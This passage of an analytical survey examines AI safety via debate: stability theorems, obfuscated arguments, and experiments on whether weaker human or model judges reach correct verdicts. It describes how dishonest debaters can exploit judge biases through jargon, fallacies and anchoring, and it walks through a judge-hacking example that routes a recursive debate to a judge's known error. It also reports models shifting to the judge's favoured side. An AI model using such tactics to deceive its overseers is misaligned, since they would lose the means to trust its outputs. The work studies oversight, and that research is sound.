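If Bob lies and says 0.6, Alice's initial reward falls to 0.0375 on average. She then says that 0.6 is too low, and earns (0.9 − 0.6)/4 = 0.075 because Bob's probabilities for the individual studies imply 0.9 for the whole claim. Next she picks a study that did find the drug effective, to which Bob gave a probability of 0.8. The judge confirms the finding, and she earns another 0.2. Her total is 0.3125, which Bob loses, and this is five times what he would have lost by being honest.

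An obfuscated argument no longer helps Alice. Suppose she defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are consistent because he is certain that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten, the judge finds the subclaim true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false, and Alice would have won nine debates out of ten.

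### The arguments it accepts

Bob can now defeat an argument by doubting many of its parts a little, and this could defeat a correct argument too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable when she is honest. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and several answers may be wrong at once. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that these mistakes change the conclusion is never more than ρ × ε.

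If two thirds of studies support the drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, as with the published papers discussed earlier, so ρ is 4. The 1,000-step argument is far less stable. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being the error, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 1,000.

The main theorem has two parts:

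- **Honest Alice.** If her argument is stable and she can answer every question that arises in it, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of subclaims. This holds however much computing power Bob has.
- **Dishonest Alice.** For any strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payoff to at most her rate of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus an error that he can make small with more computation. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

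Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Under these conditions, if she fixes her strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at equilibrium, where ε is a small tolerance. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in this theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability.

An unstable argument loses on average even when it is sound, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from an unstable argument for something false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They also think it natural to distrust an argument that combines many imprecise human judgements and would fail if any one of them were slightly off. This distrust is reasonable for drug trials but not for mathematics, where a proof can be certain even though it depends on every step. They suggest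 that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and use debate only for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

The size of ρ also determines how much work debate saves. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds of subclaims. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is 64 debates. Bob has to consider every combination of subclaims, so Alice can use only a few at a time and would have to arrange her 1,000 steps as three rounds of ten. This gives a ρ of 10, so training needs on the order of 1,000 debates, as many as there are steps. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better, and infer that progress now depends on assuming something about the structure of human judgement.

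Another limitation is that the theorem shows a good reply exists for Bob but not how he could learn it. The proof builds the reply by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure cannot be run.

### A test with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator with reinforcement learning. Both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small language model, and debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the judge's place and decided the final claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to those decisions, and updated the prover after every fifth batch.

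Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover usually lost and hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it could read the passage. An eight-billion-parameter version did no better in 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

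Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because rules that reward honesty in equilibrium may not give a model anything to learn from before it reaches that equilibrium. In their account, bad subclaims made the judge's decisions noisy, noisy decisions kept the estimator from learning, and a poor estimator gave the prover little to exploit. That is plausible, but models this small could fail simply because they cannot break down a question about a long passage. Guan and Hou acknowledge that limits on model size and computing power probably contributed. They also used short debates and did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol would resist it. They propose starting with claims that a program can check, and training the estimator separately before the two models compete.

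### Evidence that shares a mistake

Even when the judge can check each piece of evidence, it still has to decide what the pieces show together. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that research the safety of their successors. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes an argument and reports no experiments. It concerns questions that have no clear criteria for a good answer and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

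In their example, ten research papers each provide evidence that a new system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A debate could confirm every detail of every paper without revealing which of these figures is closer to the truth.

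Stability offers some protection, because its definition allows for mistakes that occur together. Suppose the debaters agree that the system is safe if at least one of the ten papers is sound. Only an error in all ten could overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 1, and the guarantee is that the chance of error is at most 20%, rather than one in ten million. But somebody first has to agree that one sound paper would be enough, which is the kind of judgement the debate was supposed to help with.

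Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols cannot satisfactorily recombine uncertain, correlated answers. They add that breaking a question down often leaves parts that still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a different system. Experts may disagree about such a part even after reading everything. Breaking the question down is still worthwhile if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true for questions like these.

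### When the judge lacks a concept

When a judge lacks a concept, and not just time, the debater needs to replace that concept with something simpler. Alice replaces Bayes' rule with a count of the patients, which takes a few sums.

One way to encourage such replacements is to train systems to give answers that a weaker checker can verify. In a prover-verifier game, a prover with no opponent tries to convince a verifier. Kirchner and colleagues used such games in 2024 to make language models' output easier to follow. Li and colleagues mention a debate-like method from large-scale training in mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Methods like these can favour the clearest argument a system can write, but an argument that is both clear and short may not exist.

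Concepts often depend on other concepts, so replacing them with simpler ones can make an argument much longer. If each step takes ten simpler steps to explain, three layers of explanation turn one step into 1,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues more generally that a version of a computation that people can judge may be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the version the system itself can judge is quite short. An honest expert who translates an argument for a novice may therefore end up with a long chain in which every step matters, which is just what a dishonest debater would produce. Even the expert may be unable to find a mistake in the translation, because it no longer contains the concepts that make the subject easy for the expert.

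Some concepts can't be translated into terms the judge understands. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed to verify, from knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in data. A radiologist's skill at recognising tumours comes from seeing patterns. Adding premises also doesn't help a judge who, like Carroll's tortoise, lacks a basic rule of inference. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some arguments about advanced AI will depend on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that a system has learned from vast amounts of data.

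Barnes and Christiano think that in such cases people need a way to trust what a model has learned from its data without verifying each conclusion in a debate. The judge would then rely on the model, as the fifth standard allows, and would need a track record for it. To build one for a concept that no person shares, someone would first have to find questions on which the model makes predictions that people can check.

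## Whether correct answers win before weaker judges

Debaters cannot always break a sound argument into steps the judge can check, so how often the right side still wins has to be measured. Researchers have done this by holding debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the judge gets them right. The debaters in the experiments discussed here were people or existing models instructed to argue for an answer. None were trained on the judge's verdicts, so they had little chance to learn what sways a particular judge.

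A judge's accuracy after debates is informative only when compared with what the judge could have achieved without them. Getting 70% of questions right is a good result if the judge would have got 50% right alone, but a poor one if the model that argues both sides would answer 75% correctly when asked directly. In that case, the judge would have done better to accept the model's answers.

### When the judge has not read the text

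In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave human judges one or two turns of debate about a story they had not read. Kenton and colleagues report that this did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates between people, most of them experienced competitive debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

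Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with stronger models. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time, respectively. They also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade. Judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when an opponent can respond.

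These gains depended on software that verified quotations. Without it, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge would be unable to tell. The quotations also supplied the information the judge lacked, and someone who reads the decisive passage can usually see what follows from it. But the judge in the medical example has every number it needs and lacks a way to combine them, so quotations from a hidden document wouldn't help. Success with hidden texts shows that debate can make up for missing information, but is little evidence that it can supply missing inferences.

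### When the judge already has an opinion

People were more likely to have opinions about the pandemic than about an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. They judged a claim before and after each session, in which GPT-4o argued for one or both sides over three rounds, citing sources.

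Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The difference came mostly from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy was 71.1% after debates and about 56% after consultancies. Sceptical judges improved under both protocols, to 69.0% and 64.3% respectively, and the gap between the two could be due to chance.

The opponent helped mainly by protecting judges who had started with the right answer. When a consultant argued for a false answer, these judges were persuaded in about half of the sessions. Judges with little confidence in their first answer were especially easy to mislead. Among those who had been right, 40.7% changed to the wrong answer after a consultancy, compared with 11.8% after a debate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes a similar weakness in ordinary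 conversations with a single model.

 In this 2026 study, models persuaded people who had little confidence in their first answer of falsehoods as easily as of truths.

Debate was not clearly better than consultancy at correcting judges who had started with the wrong answer. Among those who were also very confident, debate corrected 33.3% and consultancy 41.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

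The experiment was also a milder test of bias than its recruitment suggests. Before any debate, the mainstream group judged 64.2% of the claims correctly and the sceptical group 62.0%, so a person's general attitude to COVID-19 made little difference to how they judged these claims. The judges also rarely faced emotional pressure. When Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the persuasive strategies in the transcripts, the most common was presenting conflicting evidence, while appeals to empathy and attempts to build rapport were rare.

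A judge may also have an opinion about the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time, but not always. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. All participants could question it freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

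Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people may have achieved some of this success by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model. A team can score well this way even if the person never evaluates an argument.

### When nobody knows the right answer

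The experiments so far count a debater as lying whenever it defends a wrong answer, but a debater may believe the wrong answer it defends. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore looked at what the debaters believed. They asked four language models about moral dilemmas and controversial opinions, and kept 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when they reworded the question. The models then argued both for and against their own positions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

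Every model persuaded the judge more often when it argued for its own position. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when they had another model, GPT-5, compare individual arguments, it preferred those that debaters had made against their own positions and rated them as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions may explain both results. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, Haiku chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. If language models tend to share moral opinions, a debater that argues for its own position will often be arguing for the side the judge already favors, and would win more often without giving better reasons.

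When the researchers told a debating model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side.

### When the judge lacks specialist knowledge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also uses questions with known answers, about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions and arranged for about half of each group to start with a false general belief about the topic. Nobody judged more than one debate.

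Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, which could be due to chance.

The different starting points make this comparison less impressive than it looks. If the debates had merely confused everyone so much that they guessed, accuracy in the debate group would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, more than half of the observed gain. The consultancy group started near 50% and could not have improved in this way. Even after a debate, more than four people in ten gave the wrong answer.

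Verdicts given with more confidence were somewhat more likely to be correct. Verdicts from people who rated their confidence after the debate at 85 or more out of 100 were 75% accurate, but these made up little more than a quarter of the total.

Model judges started with far more knowledge than people, and the effect of debate depended on the model:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
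|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically significant. The correct facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models could learn little from a debate but could still be misled by it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a model judge would do on questions beyond its knowledge.

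The researchers also instructed judge models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers had told each judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if it heard strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model resolved these conflicting instructions as much as how it responded to evidence.

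### Panels of judges

If judges make independent mistakes, a panel should be more accurate than its members. The researchers tested this by grouping verdicts that individuals had already given. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any protocol with human judges. Both voting methods gained nearly 20 percentage points, only slightly more than the 16 points individuals gained, so most of the improvement came from the debates rather than the voting.

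Discussing a debate did not help people judge it correctly. In groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, 63.0% of participants were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. Among people who discussed a debate with two language models, the share who were right rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Discussion could make model judges less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop was largest for panels that started with a correct majority, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Simple voting avoided this loss but did not significantly improve on the judges' accuracy before the debate.

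Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, which combined different models and gave them different personas, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. Conformity seems to be the reason. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, whereas a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels of three, the rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. Because the researchers varied the models and personas together, it is unclear which made the difference.

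### When the judge lacks skill

In other experiments, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at working out the answer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared these tasks with hidden-text tasks. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. On the hidden-text tasks, the judge was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone without the text. But on mathematics, coding and logic, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

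They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only this model found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge did slightly worse if the model had chosen correctly and much better if it had chosen wrongly.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker judge. In their protocol, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, both models may give more speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Because the critic is free to agree, neither model has to defend a view it rejects. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

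The judges were scored by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can be high even for a judge who approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 70% accurate without detecting any errors. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. This judge would score 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for an average of 0.41.

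In a May 2026 paper, debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The judges improved mainly because the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

According to the paper, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's objection rather than just summarising it. The two pairings that did not benefit met neither condition, so the experiment cannot show whether meeting only one would be enough. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

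Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
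| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
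| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes for debate over consultancy. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did with debate, so debate came out ahead only because consultancy had lowered the judge's score.

The post changes the paper's second condition to say that a judge starts to verify arguments only above a certain level of capability, which varies by subject. This would explain why the same gpt-oss judge benefited from debate on mathematics but not on code. But nobody has measured this threshold separately from the results it is supposed to explain, so it can't yet be used to predict whether debate will help a new judge.

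In the pairings where debate clearly helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening and little from the later speeches, which is surprising if the value of debate lies in each side answering the other. One commenter on the post objected that the protocol is closer to a grader with assistance than to adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it is not adversarial. Their results show that a weaker judge can benefit from a sincere critic, but not that it can cope with one trying to win with a false objection.

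### Checking a claim and accepting testimony

Suppose a critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list. A judge who works through the program with an empty list is checking the claim, while a judge who writes that the critic has found a bug, and rejects the program for that reason, is accepting testimony. If the critic is usually right, both judges will usually be right too.

The difference affects whether the verdict is legitimate. The first judge has its own reason to reject the program, so the critic has not begged the question against it. The second judge has only the critic's word, which would be a good enough reason under the fifth standard if the judge had evidence that the critic was reliable.

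To see which of these the judges were doing, Elasky and colleagues reviewed both right and wrong verdicts and reported how often judges did some verification of their own before reaching a right one. In the pairings that benefited from debate, judges did so in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it mostly stopped checking once a critic had spoken.

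Cases where the critic is wrong are more revealing, because a judge who checks should often notice. In the June post, the Qwen3.5-35B judge labelled 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that their judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, although they had told the judges to verify the solution for themselves.

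This is hard to reconcile with the earlier review, in which the same judge appeared to verify 98% of the time. The 98% figure may cover only correct verdicts, or the judge may write out derivations that simply follow the critic's. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, where even a careful judge would do worse. A cleaner test would keep the problem the same and replace the critic's correct objection with a plausible false one.

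### Letting the experts settle it themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the two experts cooperate instead of competing. Each expert looks for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on, and may then adopt the other's answer. The judge sees the discussion and decides. The researchers tested this on 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The main judges were two much weaker models, which answered only about 20% of the questions correctly on their own.

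The judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates in which each expert had to keep its original answer. Every debate had one right and one wrong answer, so 49.2% is no better than guessing. When the judges saw the two experts' separate arguments, without any exchange between them, they were right 57.0% of the time.

However, the judge contributed almost nothing to the better result. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the GPT-4o-mini judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Always believing the more accurate expert in each pair, with no discussion, would have given 64.6% accuracy. A judge would need to know which expert was more accurate, but a modest track record would be enough to show that.

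The judge accepts more than 99% of what the experts tell it, including cases in which both have settled on the wrong answer. It is therefore better described as deferring to the experts than as verifying their consensus, which is how Jiang and colleagues describe it. Deference may be reasonable if the experts are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume they generally are, but it offers little protection when they are not. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could learn something from the arguments.

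### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Accuracy is stronger evidence of legitimacy under some standards than others. It is close to what matters under the first standard, because it shows whether debate favours the truth. Under the fifth, it gives the judge a track record to rely on. But if legitimacy depends on the judge's reasons or on how its mind was changed, accuracy is only indirect evidence.

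Suppose one judge always votes for the more fluent debater, and the debater with the right answer happens to be more fluent in 80% of debates. Another judge checks the arguments and is also right 80% of the time. But if all debaters become equally fluent, the first judge's accuracy will fall to 50%.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's false arguments were so clumsy that judges could tell it had the wrong side. This was a sensible way to choose between two answers, but it required no understanding of the story and worked only because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants with the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

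Michael and colleagues also examined why judges made mistakes in debates between people. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 13% the judge had relied on superficial behaviour. They did not classify the reasons for the correct verdicts, which made up 84% of the total. A judge who relies on superficial behaviour will sometimes choose the right answer, so some of those verdicts may have been reached for equally poor reasons.

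A follow-up question can help separate good reasons from bad ones. After the debate about the medical test, for example, the judge could answer a similar question about a test for another disease, with different error rates and without the debaters' help.

One condition in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closest to such a test. People read a debate about one aspect of a technology and then answered a question about another. They were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% before the debate. The researchers take this to suggest that the benefit carried over, but the result is not significantly better than guessing. The questions also tested whether people had revised a general belief about the technology, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that they could use an unfamiliar method of reasoning on their own.

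## Whether the judge's biases can be exploited despite an opponent

A judge who votes for the more fluent debater will be right whenever that debater has the right answer, but a debater who notices this habit can exploit it. Defenders of debate expect the opponent to expose this, so it matters whether techniques aimed at a judge's biases still work when an opponent argues the other side.

### Detective stories with one manipulated side

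In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, the one readers of a mystery website had suspected most. The judges had not read the story. Each side first set out facts that favoured it, then made its accusation, then answered the other side. Debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any.

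The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring** changes where earlier information reappears in the argument, so that a first impression colours what follows.
- **Fallacies** are pieces of bad reasoning of seven kinds, including false dilemmas, straw men and begging the question.
- **Jargon** is technical or legal-sounding language that adds no information.
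- **Length** means a longer case, with one more supporting reason.

Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones (four techniques, each in two versions on each side), for a total of 68 debates. Each participant judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. After the researchers removed people who had read implausibly fast or failed a check on the story, 369 participants remained.

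Verdicts moved towards the side that used a manipulation technique by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The first speaker won 67% of the debates in which it used a technique and 50% of those in which its opponent did. The average shift is half that gap.

| Technique | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
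| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. The plan allowed for only 80 judges per technique, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size, and it cannot show which technique works best. It provides even less evidence about begging the question, which was only one of the seven fallacies.

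### Why both sides used the techniques

If only the side accusing the innocent suspect had used jargon and the judges had then made more mistakes, the jargon might have made that side more persuasive, or it might have confused the judges so much that they guessed. Guessing lowers the accuracy of any judge who normally does better than chance. Giving jargon to the truthful side separates these explanations, because that side would lose votes if jargon confused the judges and gain votes if it persuaded them.

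The design also controls for how guilty each suspect looks. A judge may choose the innocent suspect because the evidence against him is strong, whatever the style of the speeches. But each suspect's accuser uses the techniques equally often, so how guilty a suspect looks cannot produce an overall shift towards the side using them.

A study that only counted correct verdicts could have missed the effect. Suppose the truthful side wins 60% of unaltered debates, and a technique raises its user's win rate by nine percentage points. The truthful side then wins 69% when it uses the technique and 51% when its opponent does. Averaged over the two cases, the judges are still right 60% of the time, even though the technique has changed many verdicts.

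### An opponent who did not reply to the technique

The experiment is a limited test of the case for debate because Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches. The opponent therefore answered the original argument and never mentioned the jargon or the fallacy. It is as if Alice had replaced her count of the patients with a speech about competent epidemiologists, and Bob had kept objecting to the count.

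Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway judges even when the other side can respond. However, the opponents in their study spoke but could not respond to the technique itself. The result shows that hearing the other side's case is not enough to protect a judge. It does not show whether a capable opponent could undo the effect by pointing out what the manipulator is doing, which is what the first standard of legitimacy requires.

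Another limitation is how the researchers selected debates. Six language models judged each manipulated debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side, compared with the unaltered debate, and no model changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and a typical first attempt would probably move people less. But training a debater to win would also select for manipulations that work, so the selected ones may be closer to what a judge would eventually face.

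Selection may also have favoured better speeches, so some of the shift may be legitimate persuasion. A rewritten speech can change a model's verdict by explaining the evidence more clearly, and the longer speeches contained an extra reason that a judge could properly consider.

The judges were also unusually easy to sway. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall, which is hardly better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. However, the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier, and four stories are too few to tell. Judges who had seen a decisive piece of evidence might have been much harder to sway.

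### Whether noticing a technique disarms it

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed a bias and, if so, on which side. Of those who saw a manipulated debate, only 30% correctly identified the side, and 11% identified the technique. The 88 people who correctly identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

This may be evidence that judges can discount a technique once they recognise it, and so that an opponent could help by naming it, but the judges were questioned only after the verdict. Having just voted against a debater, they may have been more willing to call that debater biased, in which case the vote explains the answer rather than the other way round. A better test would have the opponent name the technique in half of the debates, before the judge decides. It would also need opponents who make the same accusation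 falsely, because if judges discount every speech that is called manipulative, dishonest debaters can use the accusation to discredit honest ones.

Among the 242 judges who explained their decisions, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Attending to physical evidence may have helped mainly in stories where it pointed to the culprit. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they vote, as researchers have proposed for courts.

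### Confirmation bias without an opponent

A judge can also be biased before hearing any argument. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They first gave their own view, then saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check that answer.

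The list did not make people more accurate. Those who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always believed GPT-4. After research, people's confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

Their written explanations suggest why it rose at all for wrong answers. Many had looked for something that contradicted the answer, failed to find it and treated the failure as support. One person who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". For someone who knows little about surgery, a 20-minute search that finds nothing is weak evidence. The list could have pointed them to the contradiction, but experts thought only 39% of its suggestions on the wrongly answered questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

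An opponent has a motive to find the fact that these people missed, and could present it without waiting for the judge to look in the right place. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates of several turns, so their results do not show whether that would have been enough. Their results do point to a risk that a judge who knows or correctly guesses which answer the model would give if asked directly may lean towards it before the first speech. For example, if the question is whether a model is telling the truth about its own aims, the judge already knows what the model says about them. Most debate experiments avoid this problem by assigning sides at random and not telling the judge which one the model believes.

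### Steering a debate towards the judge's mistakes

The biases discussed so far affect how a judge weighs whole speeches. Many of the theoretical protocols leave the judge only one small question, such as whether two numbers add up to a third, so jargon and length matter less.

Judge hacking means gaining the judge's approval by exploiting its errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Unfortunately, the debaters also decide which question comes last.

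The disputed sum shows how this could happen. Suppose the 1,024 numbers are handwritten, and the judge always misreads the 141 at entry 312 as 147. The true total is 50,000.

1. Alice claims that the total is 50,006.
2. When she splits the list, she gives the correct sum for the half without entry 312 and adds six to the sum for the other half.
3. Bob points to the false half, as he should. Alice splits it again, and again puts the extra six in the part that contains entry 312.
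4. After ten halvings, Alice claims that entry 312 is 147. The judge looks it up, reads 147 and rules in her favour.

Bob makes no mistake. He follows the only error in Alice's argument, and it leads him to the one entry that the judge misreads. The judge reads the other 1,023 entries correctly, so it would score 99.9% on a test of randomly chosen entries, yet Alice can win every time, even if the same judge is asked to look again.

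A real bias would work in the same way. The judge in the medical example can add and divide, but finds it obvious that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is right about 95% of the people it flags. If Alice defends a false claim about a screening programme, she can build her argument so that this kind of inference is its only false step. Bob may still have a reply, such as asking for a count of the patients, if the rules let him replace the question with simpler ones, but he loses under a protocol that ends with the judge's answer to that step.

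### What a jury can and cannot repair

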